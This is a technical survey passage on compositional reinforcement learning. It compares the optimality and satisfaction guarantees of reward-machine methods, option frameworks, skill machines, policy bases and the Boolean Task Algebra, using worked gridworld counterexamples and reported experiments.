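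During training, an option receives the machine's reward, plus a bonus r⁺ if the machine moves to the intended state or a penalty r⁻ if it moves to another one. Every move updates all the options, as in CRM. A higher-level table stores a value for each combination of square, machine state and option. When an option ends after k steps, its entry shifts towards the sum of the discounted reward collected and γ<sup>k</sup> times the value of the best option available next.

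With r⁺ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the nearer coffee machine is worth 0.9² = 0.81 to the "get coffee" option and the farther one is worth 0.9⁴, about 0.66, so the option learns to walk to the nearer machine. A larger bonus would not change this, because both machines give the same bonus. The higher-level table then correctly lists the value of "get coffee" from the starting square as 0.9¹⁴, about 0.23. The best delivery is worth 0.9⁸, about 0.43, but no available option leads to it. This happens even though all the estimates have converged, every value has its own table entry, and every move has exactly one outcome.

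The option is trained without regard to what happens after it ends, whereas CRM's update at the coffee square includes the value of carrying coffee from there. HRM could add this value to the bonus, but the option would then suit only tasks in which the agent takes the coffee to the office.

### The Logical Options Framework

Araki and colleagues let the planner, rather than the option, choose the coffee machine. They give each subgoal its own option and require each subgoal to be true in exactly one state. The two coffee machines therefore need separate propositions, c₁ and c₂, and the task becomes "c₁ or c₂, then o".

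The formula must split into a co-safe part, which describes what has to happen, and a safety part, which describes what must not happen. The agent receives a penalty for violating the safety part. Events the agent does not control, such as a phone call cancelling a delivery, have propositions but no options.

Each option can start anywhere and stops only at its subgoal. After training, two quantities summarise it for each starting state s. R<sub>o</sub>(s) is the expected total reward until it stops, and T<sub>o</sub>(s′ | s) is the discounted probability that it stops in s′. Value iteration then computes the value of each option o for every pair of automaton state f and environment state s. Without the outside events, the update is

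Q(f, s, o) ← R<sub>F</sub>(f) · R<sub>o</sub>(s) + Σ<sub>s′</sub> T<sub>o</sub>(s′ | s) · V(f′, s′)

Here f′ is the automaton state after the agent reaches s′, V is the value of the best option there, and R<sub>F</sub>(f) is a weight, which Araki and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments.

With a reward of −1 per step and no discount, an agent carrying coffee has a value of −12 at the nearer machine and −4 at the farther one. From the start, the option for c₁ is worth −3 − 12 = −15 and the option for c₂ is worth −5 − 4 = −9, so the planner chooses c₂ and finds the nine-step delivery. Araki and colleagues also tested a greedy method that always picks the next subgoal it can reach with the smallest loss of reward. It learned as quickly but collected less reward on tasks that offered such a choice.

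When the task changes, the options stay the same and only value iteration has to run again. This took 10 to 50 iterations in the experiments and needed no new data from the environment.

### The conditions for satisfaction and optimality

Theorem 3.1 of Araki and colleagues states that the resulting policy satisfies the task and earns the same expected return as the best policy over single moves. Besides one state per subgoal, it has these conditions:

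- The agent can get from any environment state to any other.
- From every automaton state, some sequence of subgoals leads to the goal state, whatever the outside events.
- The best policy for each option always reaches its subgoal.
- The best way of choosing options always reaches the automaton's goal state.
- The agent knows from the start which outside events will occur. Only optimality needs this condition, not satisfaction.

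The third and fourth conditions concern the result of optimisation, so a designer cannot check them by inspecting the environment alone. Araki and colleagues suggest meeting them by making every environment reward negative but finite, keeping the weights R<sub>F</sub> positive, and ending an episode only at the goal. The total reward is then finite if the agent reaches the goal and negative infinity if it never does.

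That argument needs a discount factor of 1, the value used in the experiments. With γ = 0.9, wandering forever with a penalty of 1 per step gives a total penalty of only 10. If the only way to the coffee crosses a decoration on the third step, for a penalty of 100, getting the coffee gives a total penalty of more than 80. The best option policy therefore stays away from the coffee, so the third condition fails.

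In this theorem, "satisfies the task" means satisfying only the co-safe part. The penalty for breaking a decoration is finite and the penalty for not finishing the delivery is infinite, so the agent breaks the decoration if it can't finish the delivery otherwise. Araki and colleagues note that ending the episode at the first violation reverses this priority. The agent then respects the safety rule, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it completes the task.

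### How much depends on one state per subgoal

Most of the optimality result depends on each option ending in only one place. The reward available from the rest of the task then does not depend on the route taken to the subgoal, so the best route to the subgoal is also the best for the whole task. The planner only has to choose which subgoals to reach and in what order. With one proposition for both coffee machines, the "get coffee" option would again walk to the nearer one, and the delivery would take 15 steps.

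Two of Araki and colleagues' test environments broke the rule. In both, a simulated robot arm had to reach places in continuous space, so each subgoal was a small sphere containing infinitely many states. A reward-machine learner needed about ten times as many training steps as their method but eventually earned more reward. Araki and colleagues suggest that it learned to swing the arm through one sphere in a way that helped it reach the next, which separately trained options cannot do.

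The rule must also cover any memory in the safety part. The paper's appendix extends the theorem to safety rules with memory, which a second automaton tracks. Suppose the agent may step on wet paint once but receives a penalty of 100 the second time. There is paint on the 3-step route to the only coffee machine and in the only doorway to the office, which is 4 steps from the coffee machine. A paint-free route to the coffee machine takes 5 steps.

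The coffee option takes the short way because the first step on paint carries no penalty. The agent must then step on paint again to enter the office, so the total for the delivery is 3 + 4 + 100 = 107, compared with 5 + 4 = 9 for the clean way. Each subgoal has one square and the theorem's listed conditions hold, but the policy is far from optimal. The coffee option always ends on the same square, but it can end in different states of the safety automaton. The theorem holds only if each subgoal fixes both the square and the automaton state.

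### Whether randomness breaks it

If the task fixes the order of the subgoals, random moves don't cause a problem by themselves. The coffee option still ends on the coffee square even if the agent slips on the way, so the expected return for the rest of the task is the same.

The result fails under randomness when the agent can choose between subgoals. Suppose the task is only to get coffee from either machine A or machine B, each at the end of its own 10-step corridor. A lift takes one step and lets the agent out in one of the corridors at random, one step from the machine. The best policy is to take the lift and use the machine in that corridor, which always takes 2 steps.

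The option for A cannot use machine B. If it takes the lift, it ends up near B half the time and has to walk 19 steps to A. The lift route therefore takes 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 19 = 11 steps on average, one more than the corridor. Both options use the corridors, so the agent needs 10 steps whichever it picks. Each machine has its own proposition and square, the agent can get from anywhere to anywhere, and every step has a reward of −1. Theorem 3.1 therefore needs deterministic dynamics, or at least tasks in which chance cannot change which subgoal is best.

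Letting the agent choose again after every step would not help here, because neither option ever takes the lift. Choosing again would help if a 6-step passage joined the two places where the lift stops. Each option would then need 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 7 = 5 steps on average by lift, so both would take it. An agent that runs its option to the end would need 5 steps on average, and one that can switch options after leaving the lift would need 2. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) separate the loss from committing to finish a subtask from the loss due to the policies that the agent learns under that commitment. The commitment adds 3 steps on average when the passage exists, but without the passage the whole loss comes from the option policies.

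*Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks* (Kuric, Infante and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar case called Double Slit. The agent moves one column to the right at every step and can also steer up, down or further right, while a random wind blows it up or down by up to three squares. It may finish at either of two goals. The best policy keeps the agent between them as long as possible, but the Logical Options Framework has one policy per goal and must choose a goal at the start. The framework earned −22.7 on average, while a method with an additional policy for reaching either goal, without preference, earned −19.7. The spreads were wide, at 5.72 and 3.65, so these results are weaker evidence than the argument.

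### Skill machines: what exists and what the planner finds

In the skill machines of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, the agent learns skill primitives before it sees any task. These are value functions for reaching each proposition. In each state of the reward machine, the agent uses a Boolean combination of them.

To construct a skill machine, the planner runs value iteration on the reward machine alone, as is done for reward shaping. With γ = 0.9, getting coffee has value 0.9, delivering it has value 1 and breaking a decoration has value 0. In each state, the planner takes the highest-valued transition as the goal and the zero-valued transitions as constraints. In u₀, the agent therefore uses the skill "reach coffee and never touch a decoration".

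This plan counts every transition as one step, however far the agent has to walk. When the task is to deliver coffee and mail, fetching either first has value 0.81, so the plan gives no reason to start with the nearer one. HRM can learn to start with the nearer one because its higher-level table includes the agent's square. The planned policy, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe as recursively optimal, takes 15 steps in the example with two coffee machines.

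Their Theorem 3.3 states that every task has a skill machine under which the optimal policy always picks a highest-valued action. The proof assigns each machine state the skill that achieves exactly the propositions the optimal policy makes true there. But the two coffee machines have the same label, so one skill covers both. With γ = 0.9, the value used in the paper's office experiments, this skill's highest-valued actions lead to the nearer coffee machine, and the optimal first step is not among them.

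The proof does work with γ = 1. The skill's value is then the probability of reaching coffee, which is 1 in both directions, so the optimal step ties for the highest value. This tie is enough for the theorem, but an agent that follows the skill machine cannot tell which of the tied actions is optimal. The theorem also does not show how to find the right skill machine without knowing the optimal policy.

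Under Theorem 3.4, the policy from the skill machine that the planner actually builds is satisficing if the task can be satisfied and every condition on a transition of the reward machine is achievable from every environment state. The proof is that the agent can always achieve the transition the planner has chosen, and with γ below 1 each such transition leads to a machine state with a higher value, so the agent cannot loop and must reach an accepting transition. "Achievable" has to mean achievable without violating the constraints on the way, because otherwise reaching a coffee machine surrounded by decorations would count. The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics, as the paper does in general.

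### A one-way door

If the nearer coffee machine is in a room whose door locks behind the agent, the skill machine still directs the agent there, and the agent can never leave. The skill machine therefore satisfies the task with probability 0. The farther coffee machine is still 5 steps away and 4 from the office, so other policies can complete the delivery in nine steps with probability 1. All moves are deterministic and all labels are correct. Theorem 3.4 does not apply, because an agent inside the room cannot reach the office.

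CRM would learn to use the farther machine, because carrying coffee inside the locked room has value 0. The Logical Options Framework would also avoid the room if each machine had its own option, since its planner accounts for where an option ends.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran nearly the same test by turning one coffee square into a trap the agent cannot leave. Their skill machine failed from starting squares closer to the trap, and HRM converged to the same performance. When they used the skill machine only to guide exploration for Q-learning, the agent learned the optimal policy.

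In a second test, the agent had to reach the office but was not allowed to enter it before getting coffee. The formula also permits both to happen at once, which completes the task in a single transition of the automaton. In the plan, this transition has value 1, and getting coffee first has value 0.9. The planner therefore chose the single transition, which requires a square that is both a coffee machine and the office. The building had no such square, so the assumption did not hold and the skill machine failed completely.

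### Weaker guarantees and better results on a long task

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also compared methods with different guarantees on four office tasks, all of which forbid breaking decorations:

1. Deliver coffee.
2. Visit A, B, C and D in order.
3. Deliver coffee and mail.
4. Deliver mail until none is left, then deliver coffee while there are people in the office, then visit A, B, C, D and A again.

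One experiment mixed all four tasks, and the other three each used a single task (Task 1, 3 or 4). Each experiment lasted 400,000 steps, and results are averages over 60 runs. The skill machines used 11 primitives, which the agent learned once in 100,000 steps.

| Method | Guarantee with tables | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on the product | Globally optimal in the limit | Not learned |
| CRM | Globally optimal in the limit | Not learned |
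| HRM | May settle on a detour | Learned |
| Skill machine | Satisficing if every transition is achievable | Solved without further training |
| Skill machine with Q-learning | Globally optimal in the limit | Learned |

The results are consistent with the convergence theorem, which doesn't limit how long learning can take. Nangue Tasse and colleagues credit the success of HRM and skill machines to temporal composition. An HRM option receives a bonus as soon as it completes its step of the task, and a skill machine starts with skills that already work. Q-learning and CRM must propagate value back from the end of the task, one move at a time and through every machine state. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 moves away is discounted to about 0.00003 of its value.

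It is also doubtful that the convergence theorem covers Task 4. The agent observes only its square, but the labels also indicate whether any mail remains and whether anyone is in the office. If these facts change without the agent seeing it, pairs of square and machine state do not form an MDP.

The combined method offers both a good start and a strong guarantee. It runs ordinary Q-learning, but picks greedy actions using the larger of γ times the learned value and (1 − γ) times the skill machine's value. Early in training, the skill machine's values are larger and guide the agent through the task. The update rule is unchanged, so the limit guarantee still holds as long as the agent keeps exploring. This method started well above the baselines and reached its final performance sooner.

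Theorem 3.4 also assumes exact primitives. In a game where the agent saw only pixels and learned its primitives with neural networks, skill machines came close to optimal on average over 100 runs. On the tasks with harder constraints, small errors in the primitives sometimes accumulated and caused the agent to fail.

### A policy basis for random environments

Kuric and colleagues claim that their method "asymptotically attains global optimality, even in stochastic environments". It plans over exit states, the states in which some proposition is true. Their version of the office has six exit states (two coffee squares, two mail squares and two offices), so the same proposition can be true in several places.

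For each policy, the agent learns successor features, a vector with one entry per exit state. In the simplest version, each entry is the discounted probability that the policy ends at that exit. The vector does not depend on the task. A planner assigns a value to each exit, then calculates the policy's value by multiplying each entry by the value of its exit and adding the results.

One policy per exit is enough if the dynamics are deterministic, but not in the building with the lift. With γ = 0.9, the best policy for machine A alone has the vector (0.49, 0). A policy that takes the lift and uses the nearest machine has the vector (0.405, 0.405). If both machines are equally good, the second policy has a value of 0.81, but no method that trains one policy per machine will learn it.

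Kuric and colleagues therefore learn a convex coverage set, a collection of policies that includes an optimal one for every weighting of the exits. The algorithm first finds an optimal policy for each exit alone. It then repeatedly picks the weighting where a new policy might improve the set most and learns an optimal policy for that weighting. The set is complete when no weighting offers an improvement.

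For a new task, the planner only has to find w<sub>j</sub>(u), the value of arriving at exit j when the automaton is in state u. If the arrival completes the task, this value is 1. Otherwise the update is

w<sub>j</sub>(u) ← max<sub>a, π</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> ψ<sub>i</sub><sup>π</sup>(j, a) · w<sub>i</sub>(u′)

where u′ is the automaton state after the arrival, and ψ<sub>i</sub><sup>π</sup>(j, a) is the entry for exit i when the agent takes action a at exit j and then follows π. In the example with two coffee machines, arriving at the nearer one has value 0.31 and arriving at the farther one has value 0.73. With one factor of 0.9 per step, the two plans are worth 0.9³ × 0.31 = 0.23 and 0.9⁵ × 0.73 = 0.43 from the start. HRM's option ignored the difference between the two coffee squares, but this planner includes it without retraining any policy.

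The proof has two steps. First, for any values on the exits, the complete set contains the policies needed to act optimally. Second, because of the discount, repeated updates converge to a single solution, the true optimal values of the product MDP. Neither step requires deterministic dynamics.

The proof requires a complete set of exactly optimal policies. The agent must know a fixed labelling that gives each exit at most one proposition and other states none. Training episodes must also sometimes start at each exit. The algorithm compares policies by their average value over the starting states, so without such starts, a policy could look optimal but perform poorly from an exit.

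"Globally optimal" here means maximizing expected discounted return. The learned basis therefore solves the problem of combining subtasks when outcomes are random, but the policy with the highest return still may not be the one most likely to satisfy the specification.

The main cost is the number of policies:

| | Delivery gridworld | Office gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Environment states | 225 | 121 |
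| Exit states | 4 | 6 |
| Policies in the complete set | 15 | 12 |
| Training samples, at 8,000 per policy | 120,000 | 96,000 |
| Planning cost per pass and automaton state | 60 | 72 |
| The same for the Logical Options Framework | 900 | 726 |

Planning takes less computation because it covers only the exits, not every square. With many exits, however, learning the complete set of policies can take too much computation. Kuric and colleagues suggest either stopping the learning early, which loses a bounded amount of return, or splitting the environment into smaller parts.

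In Kuric and colleagues' experiments, both methods reached optimal performance in the delivery gridworld and learned faster than Q-learning on the product. In the office, the Logical Options Framework took a longer path when fetching coffee and mail in either order. Kuric and colleagues attribute this to having two squares per proposition. They also describe the framework as having one option per exit, but six such options should be enough to find the best path if moves are deterministic. Their explanation fits better if the framework had one option per proposition.

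### Methods that pursue one subgoal at a time

*Hi-Agent* (2025) describes a system for operating a phone, in which a high-level policy proposes subtasks and a low-level policy carries them out. The paper states in Proposition 1 that a recursively optimal policy is globally optimal if the optimal sequence of actions splits into valid subtasks.

The coffee example contradicts this unless "valid" also determines where a subtask ends. The nine-step delivery consists of "get coffee" followed by "go to the office", but the recursively optimal policy takes 15 steps. The proof relies on the first high-level decision at which the two policies differ. The example has no such decision because both policies choose the same two subtasks and differ only in how they carry out the first. The proposition is plausible if every subtask has a single end state, as in the Logical Options Framework.

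*One Subgoal at a Time* contains no theorem about optimality or satisfaction probability. Its method, GenZ-LTL, uses the automaton to list the labels that would advance the task and those the agent must avoid. It trains one policy to reach any label that advances the task while avoiding the forbidden ones, and at run time it picks the subgoal with the best estimated balance of progress and safety. In experiments on 16 finite tasks not used in training, with 500 trajectories each, it succeeded in 93 to 100 per cent of trajectories and violated the specification in at most 2 per cent.

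GenZ-LTL also abandons a subgoal that takes too long, using a time limit based on the longest time any subgoal took at the end of training. In one test, the agent could finish either in a region that was both blue and green or in a magenta one, but the blue and green regions did not overlap. The agent gave up on the impossible subgoal and went to the magenta region. Such a time limit could also have helped in the office test where the skill machine kept looking for a square with both coffee and the office.

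If no subgoals remain, GenZ-LTL reports failure. The paper notes that the task may still have been possible, because an earlier greedy choice can rule out later success. It suggests that an agent that can restart in the same environment could try every sequence of subgoals in turn. This would not solve the one-way-door example if both coffee machines have the same label. The only sequence is then coffee followed by the office, and a policy that heads for the nearer machine enters the locked room every time.

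## Combining learned value functions with and, or and not

Skill machines combine learned value functions using the Boolean Task Algebra, which Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) introduced in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*. The algebra turns "and", "or" and "not" into simple arithmetic on value functions. The result is optimal without further learning if the environment is deterministic, but it can be far from optimal in a stochastic environment, even if the agent has learned every value perfectly.

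### Value functions with a goal

The algebra covers tasks in which the agent must finish at one of several goals. All tasks share states, actions and rewards along the way, every action has exactly one outcome, and rewards are not discounted. The tasks differ only in the reward for finishing at each goal, which is high for desired goals and low for the others. Each task is therefore defined by its set of desired goals. "Or" takes the union of two such sets, "and" takes their intersection, and "not" takes the complement of one set.

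Suppose a building has four rooms with a goal in the centre of each. Every step gives a reward of −0.1, finishing at a desired goal gives 2, and finishing at any other goal gives −0.1. The agent finishes by choosing the action "stay" on a goal, so it can walk across a goal without ending the episode. In the task "top" the goals in the two top rooms are desired, and in the task "left" those in the two left rooms are. The agent stands in the bottom-right room.

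An ordinary value function reflects only the best goal for its task. For "top", that is the top-right room, which is 7 steps away and has a value of 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. For "left", it is the bottom-left room, which is 8 steps away and has a value of 1.2. Only the top-left room satisfies "top and left", and neither value contains information about that room.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore add the goal as an argument. The extended value Q̄(s, g, a) is the best return from taking action a in state s and then heading for goal g. If the agent finishes at a different goal, it receives a large penalty instead of that goal's usual reward. The penalty must be at least the gap between the highest and lowest rewards times the number of steps in the longest journey the agent may have to make. The gap here is 2.1, so if that journey takes 20 steps, the penalty must be at least 2.1 × 20 = 42.

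A small penalty would not work. If the top-left room is undesired, walking there and finishing returns −1.6. With a penalty of only 1, finishing at the nearby bottom-right goal would return −1.2, which is higher, so the value for "top-left" would be the return from walking to the wrong room.

The rules for combining two tasks apply separately to each state, goal and action:

- **Or:** take the larger of the two values.
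- **And:** take the smaller.
- **Not:** add the values from the universal task, where every goal is desired, and the empty task, where none is, then subtract the task's own value.

The agent then heads for the goal with the highest combined value. From the bottom-right room, the values for the best first step towards each goal are:

| Goal | Steps | Top | Left | Top and left | Top or left | Not top |
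|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-right | 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Top-right | 7 | 1.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Bottom-left | 8 | −0.9 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Top-left | 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.6 |

For "top and left", the agent walks 15 steps to the top-left room. For "not top", it finishes in the room it is already in, although neither the "top" task nor the "left" task rewarded finishing there.

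Two base tasks give 16 combinations here, one for each set of goals. For more goals, the designer can number them in binary and train one base task per digit. With 16 goals, that means four base tasks, plus the universal and empty tasks for negation. Learning these value functions is slower than learning ordinary ones, but each move updates the values for all the goals the agent has found, much as CRM updates every machine state.

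### Why the combination is exact

The proof has four steps:

1. If the agent can reach goal g, the best policy for g does reach it, because the penalty for finishing elsewhere outweighs anything the agent could save on the way. All tasks have the same rewards before the goal, so the best route to g is the same in all of them.
2. The value therefore splits into the reward on the way and the reward at the goal: Q̄(s, g, a) = G(s, g, a) + r(g). Only r(g) depends on the task.
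3. Because G is the same in every task, the rules act only on the rewards at the goal. For "or", max(G + r₁, G + r₂) = G + max(r₁, r₂), which is the value for the combined task. The same works for "and". For "not", (G + r<sub>high</sub>) + (G + r<sub>low</sub>) − (G + r) = G + (r<sub>high</sub> + r<sub>low</sub> − r), which swaps the high reward and the low one.
4. Every successful policy finishes at one particular goal, so the best return for the whole task is the highest of the values for the separate goals.

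Steps 2 and 4 use determinism. In step 2, the agent is certain to arrive, so the size of the reward at the goal cannot affect its choice of route. On a slippery floor, the agent may not arrive, and the best route can depend on the goal reward. Suppose a safe route carries a total penalty of 1, while a quick route carries a penalty of 0.2 but fails one time in ten. With a goal reward of 10, the safe route has the higher expected return (9 against 8.8). With a goal reward of 2, the quick route does (1.6 against 1). The reward collected on the way now depends on the task, so the split no longer holds.

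This failure is harmless when each goal has only two possible rewards. The task affects the problem of reaching g only through the reward at g, so the values for g always match those of either the universal task or the empty task. Applying "or", "and" and "not" selects the right ones, whether or not the moves are random. Nangue Tasse (2024) notes in the thesis *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* that its composition proofs do not use determinism.

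Step 4 cannot be repaired in this way. When one action can lead to several goals, the value of the whole task can be higher than the value for any single goal.

### Two value functions determine all the others

The same reasoning makes most of the base tasks unnecessary. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman observed in *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* that the values for each goal come in only two forms. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) build on this observation in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*. They prove that in a deterministic MDP, the universal and empty tasks determine the extended value function of every other task. Their method copies the values for each desired goal from the universal task and the values for every other goal from the empty task.

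In the table, the value for the top-left room is 0.5 in every task that includes it and −1.6 in "not top", which excludes it. The difference of 2.1 is the gap between the two rewards for finishing, and it is the same for every reachable goal. With exact values, one value function and this constant would therefore be enough for the reachable goals.

The agent can now apply "and", "or" and "not" to the sets of goals and look up the values afterwards. With 16 goals, it learns two value functions instead of six. In gridworlds with 4, 8 and 16 goals, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found that this method reached the optimal policy with fewer training iterations per value function than the original one. In Boxman, a video game where the agent collects coloured shapes and its neural network sees only pixels, the original method needed fewer iterations per value function. It still needed more training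 in total, because it had four functions to train instead of two. Both methods ended with similar returns in both environments, so the extra base tasks brought no lasting benefit.

### When one action can lead to several goals

Suppose the agent chooses once among three actions. Action a reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6, and action b reaches goal 2 with probability 0.6. Otherwise, each leads to a dead end. Action c reaches goal 1 or goal 2, each with probability 0.5. Reaching a desired goal is worth 1, and any other outcome is worth 0, including, for now, reaching the wrong goal.

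| Action | Value for goal 1 | Value for goal 2 | Higher of the two | True value for "goal 1 or goal 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

For "goal 1 or goal 2", action c is certain to succeed. Combining the values goal by goal gives it only 0.5, so the agent picks a or b and fails four times in ten. Every number in the two goal columns is correct. The error comes from the order of two operations:

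- true value: Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s′ | s, a) · max<sub>g</sub> V(s′, g)
- combined value: max<sub>g</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, g)

The first formula picks the best goal after the outcome is known, while the second picks one goal in advance. If each action has only one outcome, the sum has a single term and the two formulas agree. Nangue Tasse swaps the two operations at this point in the proof and gives deterministic dynamics as the reason. The thesis also gives a similar counterexample, in which three actions with true values of 0.8, 0.8 and 1 receive values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5.

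The loss can be much larger with more goals. If one action reaches each of ten desired goals with probability 0.1, and another reaches only one of them, with probability 0.11, the agent prefers the second action. It then succeeds 11 per cent of the time, although the first action would always succeed.

The penalty for finishing at the wrong goal makes this problem worse. In a deterministic environment, the best policy never incurs the penalty. Here, with a penalty of 10, action c has a value of 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 for goal 1 because it ends at goal 2 half the time. The agent therefore treats c as by far the worst choice, even though both goals are desired.

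Adding the values for the two goals would give c the right value in this example, but it fails in general because each value assumes a different policy afterwards. An agent that can reach either goal with certainty would get a total of 2, as if it could finish at both. Adding is correct for the outcomes of one fixed policy, and Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, store such outcome probabilities instead of values. An agent would still need a policy that chooses c, which training for goal 1 alone or goal 2 alone never produces.

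### A different best action for every set of goals

One more policy, trained for "goal 1 or goal 2", would solve the example. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that with n goals, the agent may need a policy for each of the 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 non-empty sets of goals.

In their environment, the agent again makes a single choice, and there is one action for each non-empty set of goals. An action whose set has m goals leads to one of them at random, each with probability 1/m, and costs 0.5/m². Finishing at a desired goal earns 1. With three goals, of which 1 and 2 are desired, some of the returns are:

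- the action for {1, 2}: 1 − 0.125 = 0.875;
- the action for {1}: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5;
- the action for {1, 2, 3}: 0.667 − 0.056 = 0.611;
- the action for {1, 3}: 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

The action that matches the desired set exactly is always best. If k goals are desired, it returns 1 − 0.5/k². An action for a smaller set of desired goals is also certain to succeed, but costs more. An action for a larger set that includes them all is cheaper but sometimes misses. With d extra goals, the loss compared with the exact match, multiplied by k²(k + d)², is

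(k³ − k)·d + (k² − 0.5)·d²

This is positive whenever k and d are at least 1. If an action's set includes both desired and undesired goals but omits other desired goals, the action does worse than one whose set is the same size but contains more desired goals.

There are 1,023 different best actions with 10 goals and 65,535 with 16. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that taking the maximum or a weighted average of a small set of policies' values in each state cannot be optimal in all random environments. The policy basis of Kuric and colleagues handles randomness by storing extra policies, but it is also limited, because a complete basis needs at least one policy per set of goals in environments like this one.

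The result describes a worst case in an unusual environment, where the agent has as many actions as there are sets of goals. In a gridworld with five actions, at most five can be the best on any one square. The number of different best policies can still be large because choices on different squares combine, but the theorem does not estimate this number for such environments.

### How much slipping costs in practice

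Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also measured the loss in their gridworlds with 4, 8 and 16 goals. Each move had probability p of going in one of the three unintended directions. They set p to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and for each value trained all the value functions from scratch, with 200,000 steps per function for 4 goals and 400,000 for the larger maps. They then combined the functions for 14 sets of goals on the 4-goal map, 222 on the 8-goal map and 682 on the 16-goal map, and ran each resulting policy 200 times from random starting squares, for at most 100 steps. They repeated everything with three random seeds and compared the returns with the true optimum.

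At low slip probabilities, both the original method and the one with two value functions stayed close to the optimum. As p rose, the optimum itself fell, and both methods dropped below it. The original method degraded faster on all three maps. The table gives the average advantage of the two-function method with 16 goals, grouped by how many of the terms in the original method's formula contained "not":

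| Share of terms with "not" | Observations | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.200 |
| 20–40% | 146 | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.509 |
| 40–60% | 1,497 | 0.012 | 0.106 | 0.846 |
| 60–80% | 184 | 0.038 | 0.226 | 1.343 |
| 80–100% | 7 | 0.039 | 0.301 | 2.343 |

For comparison, finishing at a desired goal earns 2. The first and last rows are based on very few observations, but the trend also holds across the three larger groups.

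Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof attribute the difference to errors in the learned values. "Or" and "and" return one of their inputs unchanged, whereas "not" adds two learned values and subtracts a third, so three errors of size ε can add up to 3ε. The theory supports this explanation, because with exact values the two methods would produce the same numbers even on a slippery floor, so the whole difference must come from learning. Random moves make learning harder, and the constant learning rate of 0.1 keeps the estimates fluctuating. The remaining gap to the optimum comes from both learning errors and the loss from picking one goal in advance, and the experiment does not separate the two.

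The randomness in this test was also much milder than in the example with action c. The action "stay" never slipped, so the agent could not finish at a goal by accident. A slip only moved it to a neighbouring square, where it could choose its goal again. In 2020, Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran a similar test with slips in the four-room building and found policies that were identical to the optimal ones or very close to them for the 16 possible tasks. They concluded that all of the algebra's assumptions "can be violated with minimal impact". The evidence supports this for slips that only delay the agent, but not for actions that randomly determine where the episode ends.

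In Boxman, the two methods had nearly identical returns at every slip probability, and both stayed below the optimum. The five tasks there used "not" only once in total.

### Bounds on the loss

For random environments, researchers have proved limits on how much a combined policy can lose. The 2022 paper by Nangue Tasse and colleagues gives one for an agent that infers a Boolean formula for a new task from tasks it already knows. It uses a discount γ below 1 and value functions that are accurate to within ε. In the form that appears in Nangue Tasse's thesis, the loss is at most

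2/(1 − γ) · [ (w + k) · Δ + ε ]

Here Δ is the difference between the high and low rewards at the goals. The number w is 1 if the formula describes the wrong set of goals and 0 otherwise, and k is 0 if the task has exactly one desired goal and 1 otherwise.

Suppose a desired goal is worth 1 and everything else 0, so no policy can lose more than 1. If the task has two desired goals, the bound is at least 2/(1 − γ), which is more than 2 for every discount and 200 for γ = 0.99. The bound is then vacuous, even if the formula is right and the agent has learned every value perfectly. If there is exactly one desired goal and the formula is right, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2, and the bound becomes vacuous once ε reaches 0.005. The bound is therefore useful for a task such as "blue and square" when there is only one blue square, but not for "goal 1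 or goal 2".

The thesis proves a much stronger result for deterministic environments, where the error in the combined value is at most w · Δ + ε. With the right formula, combining therefore adds no error.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, allow random moves and any bounded rewards. They work with ordinary value functions, without a goal argument. The combined task pays the larger of the original rewards at each step for "or", the smaller for "and", and the negative of the reward for "not". Its true optimal value Q then satisfies:

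- or: Q ≥ max(Q₁, Q₂)
- and: Q ≤ min(Q₁, Q₂)
- not: Q ≥ −Q₁

These bounds follow from comparing rewards. For example, the best policy for the first task earns at least as much if each reward becomes the larger of the two tasks' rewards. The bounds need no further learning, but they can be loose. In the example with three actions, with a discount close to 1, the lower bound on the value of c for "goal 1 or goal 2" is 0.5, but the true value is 1. For "goal 1 and goal 2", the upper bound is 0.5, although the agent cannot finish at both goals. The lower bound for "not" is −1 whenever the agent can reach the original goal with certainty, which is uninformative because no policy can do worse than −1.

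Adamczyk and colleagues also bound the value from the other side by adding a correction C. For "or", C is the optimal value in an auxiliary task with the reward

r<sub>C</sub>(s, a) = max<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i</sub>(s, a) + γ · Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s′ | s, a) · max<sub>a′, i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s′, a′) − max<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a)

This reward measures how much the value of an action would rise if the agent could pick the task after seeing the outcome. In the example, it is about 0.5 for action c and 0 for a and b. The upper bound for c is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is exact. A second correction, D, bounds the loss of the combined policy. For an agent one step before the choice, D is about 0.4, which is also the true loss.

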